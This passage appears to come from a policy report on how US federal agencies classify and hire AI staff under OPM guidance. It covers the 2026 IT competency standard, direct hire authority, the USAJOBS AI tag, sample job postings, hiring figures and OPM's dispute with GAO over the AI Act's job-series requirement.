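Agencies must now start from the general competencies, whereas the 17 in the AI model were options to check against the job. Agencies still choose the technical competencies and set their levels, but OPM now shows how to choose them. In its worked example, a GS-13 cybersecurity job, the agency identifies 19 technical tasks and derives six technical competencies from them, such as risk management and computer network defense, all at level 4. Adding the nine general competencies gives 15 requirements. An agency can use the same method for software engineering and machine learning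 in the GS-12 AI job.

Agencies also have more IT competencies to choose from. OPM's new framework for the series has 31 general and 79 technical ones, and its profiles of common roles list the 20 most important tasks in each. One profile covers applications and software. The 14 technical competencies that OPM describes as new are in areas such as cloud engineering, data architecture and interface design. None of these is specifically about AI, so the July 2023 list is still useful.

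OPM's documents conflict on whether education can help an applicant qualify, which could decide whether someone gets the job. The standard says that education "may not be required" or used as an alternative way to demonstrate a competency, but the accompanying OPM questions and answers allow it as a proxy for specialized experience. An OPM official told Nextgov/FCW that higher education would remain one way, though not the only way, to show competency. The cautious course is to accept coursework as part of an applicant's background but still test the skill.

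The sources also disagree about applicants who fall short in one competency. Hinton (2026), in *Job Aids for the Competency Based Position Classification and Qualification Standard*, writes that applicants must reach the required level in every required competency. The standard lets an agency accept a weakness if the applicant's other strengths make up for it and the agency documents its reasons. The standard should take priority over a summary of a job aid, so an excellent developer with middling customer-service skills could still qualify.

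With these choices made, the agency can write the posting. OPM encourages agencies to advertise under a plain working title. For the GS-12 job, the central part might read:

> AI Software Developer
> Official title: IT Specialist (APPSW/AI), GS-2210-12
>
> You will guide colleagues in designing, coding, testing and maintaining software that uses machine learning, and explain technical problems to non-specialist managers. To qualify, you must meet the general competency levels for this grade and show, at level 3 (intermediate) or higher, that you can build and correct software and diagnose problems in a machine-learning model. We do not require a degree. All applicants will take a general skills assessment and a practical exercise in software and machine learning. We will rank qualified applicants by a test plan, a short written summary and a structured interview.

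The new standard covers only series 2210, so the education requirements for computer science and data science still apply. Nextgov/FCW reported that OPM is also rewriting the standards for the other series. By law, OPM can keep a minimum education requirement only for work that people can't do without that education.

### Hiring without rating and ranking

The direct hire authority of December 2023 lets an agency appoint a qualified person without rating and ranking applicants or applying veterans' preference. The agency still advertises the job and checks that applicants meet the minimum qualifications, including any selective factors. In the GS-12 example, the software and machine-learning requirements stay, but testing and written communication are no longer used as quality ranking factors. A manager can still ask about them at interview.

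This should save time when good candidates have other offers. But with no ranking, the agency doesn't have to compare applicants carefully, so it may take the first acceptable one and miss a better one. That matters less if the minimum requirements include a demanding practical exercise, because anyone who passes should be able to do the job. If the requirements amount to a résumé check, the agency could hire someone who can describe AI work well but not do it.

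The choice of series also affects whether an agency can use the authority. It covers 2210 but not data science (1560), so an agency that classified the job as data science would need another authority or the usual competitive process. But the authority extends beyond OPM's definition of AI work. DOI's bulletin *PB 24-02 Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which put the authority into effect at the department, applies it to jobs with "major duties and responsibilities supporting the integration of Artificial Intelligence". A program analyst who helps offices adopt AI tools but doesn't build them could meet that description.

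The 2026 standard probably makes direct hire slower for IT jobs. Under the old rules, a personnel specialist could often establish the minimum qualifications from a résumé. The minimum qualifications now include proficiency levels that the agency has to assess, so even a direct-hire candidate for the GS-12 job should take a test before getting an offer.

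## What agencies did with the guidance, and whether it met the law

In spring 2024, OPM told agencies it would judge its new AI hiring documents by whether more job postings used competency-based assessments, fewer relied on education, hiring managers were more satisfied and selection rates rose. These are measures of hiring and would not show whether agencies had correctly identified their AI jobs, which was the purpose of the classification guidance. The little public evidence on that consists mainly of job postings and OPM's account of its meetings with agencies.

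### Agencies' workforce plans

In its human capital reviews for fiscal 2024, OPM discussed staffing with 24 agencies. Six included AI in their workforce planning, ten were working on including it and three did not include it. OPM recorded the other five as "not addressed". Most agencies were still finding out which of their employees had AI skills and looking for ways to train the rest.

OPM gave every agency the classification guidance and the skills-based hiring guidance at these meetings. Several agencies were adding AI language to position descriptions and postings, which could range from reclassifying a job to adding a sentence about AI tools. OPM doesn't report whether any agency had applied the four tests for AI work or changed a job's title.

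Agencies recruited mainly for the chief AI officer posts that the executive order required and for roles in governance, risk management and infrastructure. The governance and risk roles fit OPM's definition of AI work worst, so the guidance was least clear about some of the jobs agencies were trying to fill. Agencies' published AI plans show no clear sign of the guidance, although personnel specialists could use it without anyone mentioning it in a strategy document.

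### The AI tag and the job postings

Because applicants had no single series code to search for, OPM and the Executive Office of the President created the AI Portal, a page on USAJOBS that gathers AI jobs in one place. An agency puts a job there by adding an "AI" tag to the announcement. The instructions for recruiters on USAJOBS list nine series:

- operations research (1515), statistics (1530), computer science (1550), data science (1560) and computer engineering (0854);
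- information technology management (2210), in most specialties only if the person works on AI products;
- management and program analysis (0343), on the same condition;
- attorneys (0905) who support AI work;
- human resources specialists (0201) who recruit AI staff.

Agencies can also use the tag to track their AI jobs, but the count would not match OPM's definition of AI work. A recruiter who hires machine-learning engineers qualifies for the tag without designing or developing anything. An agency could tag a statistician's job that has no AI duties, because the instructions set no AI condition for that series. The list leaves out health scientists and agricultural engineers, although OPM's examples of AI staff include both.

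Some agencies have adopted the "(AI)" title. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *IT Specialist (AI)* (2026) advertises a GS-12 job developing and managing AI tools. The department posted it on 9 April 2026, four days before OPM let agencies write their own parenthetical titles in series 2210. Until then, "AI" was an official title in that series only because the 2024 guidance had added it. The posting is therefore fairly good evidence that the department was using the guidance. Later postings with the same title are weaker evidence, because agencies could have chosen the title themselves.

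The Department of Labor advertised for an IT Specialist (AI) at GS-13 and GS-14 in July 2026. The duties include designing algorithms and training models, so the job easily fits OPM's definition. Labor requires a year of experience that includes AI tasks, which for GS-13 include preparing data and evaluating models. But its online test covers 14 general competencies, including teamwork, stress tolerance and reading comprehension, and no technical ones. Labor may add an interview or a work sample but doesn't commit to either, so a résumé could be its main evidence that an applicant can build a model.

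OPM used the same 14 competencies in its own 2026 posting for an IT Specialist (AI Data Engineer). It also required experience with data systems for AI and told applicants they might have a structured interview or written exercise. In another posting, OPM sought an IT Specialist (APPSW) to build and maintain AI software, but did not use the "(AI)" title it had created. The FBI's *AI Engineer* (2026) advertises a GS-9 to GS-11 job under a plain working title instead.

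In two 2026 USAJOBS postings, the Social Security Administration tells applicants that AI duties will take up most of the work, which is the threshold OPM set for the "(AI)" title. In one, the agency asks for experience with databases, machine learning and either Python or R, though it accepts a commitment to learning those two languages. In the other, open from March to September, the duties are repairing servers, managing network changes and handling help-desk tickets, and the agency asks for no AI experience. As described, that job fails the first test for AI work, which concerns the definition, and the fourth, which concerns the skills required in hiring.

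Someone may have reused an old help-desk posting. Another possible explanation is the direct hire authority the agency used, which it doesn't name. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* lists governmentwide permissions for series 2210 only in security and AI, so ordinary network support would not qualify under them. If the agency relied on the AI permission, the sentence about AI duties made direct hiring possible. These few postings show that an agency can label a job as AI work without describing any AI duties, but not how common this is.

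### What the hiring figures can show

Federal agencies had hired at least 150 AI experts by April 2024 and expected to have more than 500 by the end of fiscal 2025, according to IT Brew's *Feds issue guidance to federal workers on using AI, hiring AI experts* (2024). Those figures exclude the Defense Department, which planned to hire about 11,500. OPM (2024) announced on 12 November that the government's "AI Talent Surge" had brought in over 250 AI practitioners in the past year.

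Agencies had therefore already hired at least 150 people by about the time OPM issued the guidance. If the two figures count the same kind of people, agencies hired roughly 150 in the six months after the executive order and another 100 in the six months or so after the guidance. The comparison is rough, because both figures are minimums and OPM doesn't define "practitioner". It doesn't show that the guidance either sped up or slowed hiring.

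The effect of the guidance is hard to isolate because OPM was also doing much else to attract AI staff. It had approved direct hire in December 2023, run a large joint recruitment drive for data scientists and told agencies what extra pay they could offer. A job fair in April 2024 led to about 1,750 one-on-one conversations between agencies and applicants, and one in October led to about 3,000. An agency might have met a candidate at a fair, appointed them by direct hire and used the guidance to write the position description. Isolating the guidance's effect would require something like a comparison between agencies that adopted it early and those that didn't, and nobody seems to have made one.

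It is also unclear whether agencies reached 500. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, eight months before the target date.

### Why the count depends on the definition

The Defense Department had tried to count its AI staff before OPM published a definition. GAO reported in December 2023 that when the department's Joint AI Center interviewed people from 16 defense organisations in 2021, 11 cited the lack of a definition as a reason they had not started an AI workforce strategy.

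Parts of the department developed their own methods. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency added AI competencies to its personnel records so that managers could search for people by keyword. An Army research laboratory tracked three competencies that covered most of its AI staff. The Air Force created six codes for enlisted personnel with AI experience or training. These methods measure different things, so their results can't be meaningfully added together. Someone who took an AI course but never used it might appear in the Air Force's count but not in one based on current duties.

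The Joint AI Center also surveyed 110 civilians who identified themselves as doing AI work, and 93 replied. About a quarter were operations researchers, and smaller groups included computer scientists, IT specialists and meteorologists. The sample was too small and self-selected to represent the department. Still, operations research isn't among the three job series in which OPM found AI work most often across government, which suggests that the results depend heavily on who is asked and how AI work is defined.

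Defense officials told GAO that they didn't want to finish defining their AI workforce until OPM had acted. They planned to match their definition to OPM's AI job series once it existed, but OPM had already decided not to create one. GAO thought the department could take other steps in the meantime, such as entering codes for AI roles in its personnel systems. GAO concluded that until the department completed those steps, it could not accurately assess its AI workforce or forecast its needs.

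This raises doubt about the governmentwide estimate Congress ordered. OPM told Nextgov/FCW in February 2024 that it had finished the estimate and the forecasts, two months before it published its definition of AI work. OPM may have used a draft. But the Defense Department, one of the largest federal employers, could not reliably identify its own AI staff at the time, so any figure for the department must have been partly guesswork.

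### The dispute with GAO

OPM and GAO disagree about whether OPM has met the Act's requirement on job series. In December 2023, GAO found that OPM had neither established an AI series nor updated an existing one. GAO recommended that OPM do one or the other and also complete the estimate and forecasts, for which GAO had seen no documentation. OPM partially agreed.

In a May 2024 status note, GAO accepted that OPM had completed the estimate and forecasts but found that it had neither established nor updated a series. By then OPM had issued the classification guidance, and Hinton had written in the covering memo that the guidance "meets the requirements of the Act". GAO doesn't mention the guidance in its note, so it is unclear whether GAO had rejected this claim or hadn't yet reviewed the document.

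The wording of the Act favors GAO's position. Hinton describes the document as "supplemental guidance", and OPM wrote it after concluding that creating or updating a series would limit agencies. OPM can't easily defend that conclusion while also claiming that the document updated a series.

OPM has a better defense, though it doesn't seem to have made it publicly. The guidance added "AI" to the official titles in series 2210 and showed how to grade AI jobs in three existing series, which arguably updated those series even though OPM published the guidance separately. The April 2026 standard for series 2210 strengthens this argument by naming AI and machine-learning engineering as a specialty. The Act requires OPM to update only one series to include AI positions, and doesn't require every AI job to be in that series.

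OPM considers its work finished. A 2019 law requires agencies to report each year, with their budget requests, on GAO recommendations that have been open for at least a year. OPM's *Appendix*, which mentions events as late as December 2025, lists the status of the recommendation on the series, estimate and forecasts as "Corrective actions have been completed and are being reported to GAO". OPM doesn't name the actions, so it's unclear whether the agency is relying on the guidance alone.

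In April 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open and had not updated its explanation since May 2024. OPM and GAO could both be right if OPM has sent its evidence and GAO hasn't assessed it. GAO's recommendations aren't binding, so it can't compel OPM to act.

In September 2024, a more favorable GAO report found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the AI management and staffing requirements it examined. OPM was responsible for several, including reviewing hiring flexibilities and issuing guidance on pay. The report didn't end the dispute, because it covered only requirements from the executive order that were due by the end of March 2024, and the job series came from the Act. It also excluded the competency model, which the order didn't require until late April.

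### Outside reactions

The best-known criticism came before the guidance, so it can't count as a verdict on it. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who warned of a "talent blip", complained to Nextgov/FCW in February 2024 of "puzzling delays and lack of transparency" in OPM's response to the Act. He saw them as signs of structural problems in federal hiring. OPM issued the guidance two months later, and GAO soon accepted that the forecasts existed. That answered part of his complaint, but his point about the missing series still applied.

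When OPM released the documents, FedScoop's *OPM issues generative AI guidance, competency model for AI roles* described them as a better roadmap for hiring AI staff. No detailed outside assessment seems to have followed. The closest thing to an independent judgment is GAO's short status note, which covers only the legal requirement. No one seems to have examined whether the four tests work in practice, or whether personnel specialists in different agencies apply them the same way.

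### The guidance since 2025

OPM asked each department to send one set of comments on the guidance covering all its bureaus. It doesn't seem to have published the comments or a revised edition. Its November 2024 fact sheet lists the guidance among completed actions without mentioning any changes. If the April 2024 text is still the only edition, OPM never corrected the inconsistencies in it, such as the two versions of the 25 percent rule.

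No source confirms whether the guidance stayed in force after January 2025. OPM doesn't appear to have withdrawn or reaffirmed it when the executive order ended. The guidance probably remains valid, because title 5 of the US Code gives OPM the power to set classification policy and the Act is still in force. Hinton had cited the order as something the guidance supported, but the order was not the guidance's only legal basis.

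OPM granted the AI direct hire authority expressly to support the executive order. In July 2026, after the order had been rescinded, OPM still listed the authority as valid until the end of 2028 and still cited the order. OPM also still referred agencies to the July 2023 competencies, not the model it had validated in April 2024. So OPM didn't automatically cancel its AI hiring measures when the order ended, and it didn't always update them.

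Hinton had noted that agencies typically get a year to implement new classification policy, which in this case would have ended in late April 2025. The administration changed that January, and an agency that hadn't started by then might reasonably have waited to see what the new administration wanted.

The new administration still wanted AI staff. In a 2025 memo, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) encouraged agencies to develop and retain people with the technical experience to expand and govern AI. But OPM focused more on central recruitment. In its memo "Building the AI Workforce of the Future", OPM announced the U.S. Tech Force and several other talent programs. Bordoloi (2026) reported that in August 2026 OPM told agencies to include strategies for hiring AI and other technology staff in their fiscal 2027 staffing plans, and to use the Tech Force's pooled recruitment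 where they could. Pooled recruitment can spare an agency much of the search for candidates, but the agency still has to define the job and assign its series, title and grade.
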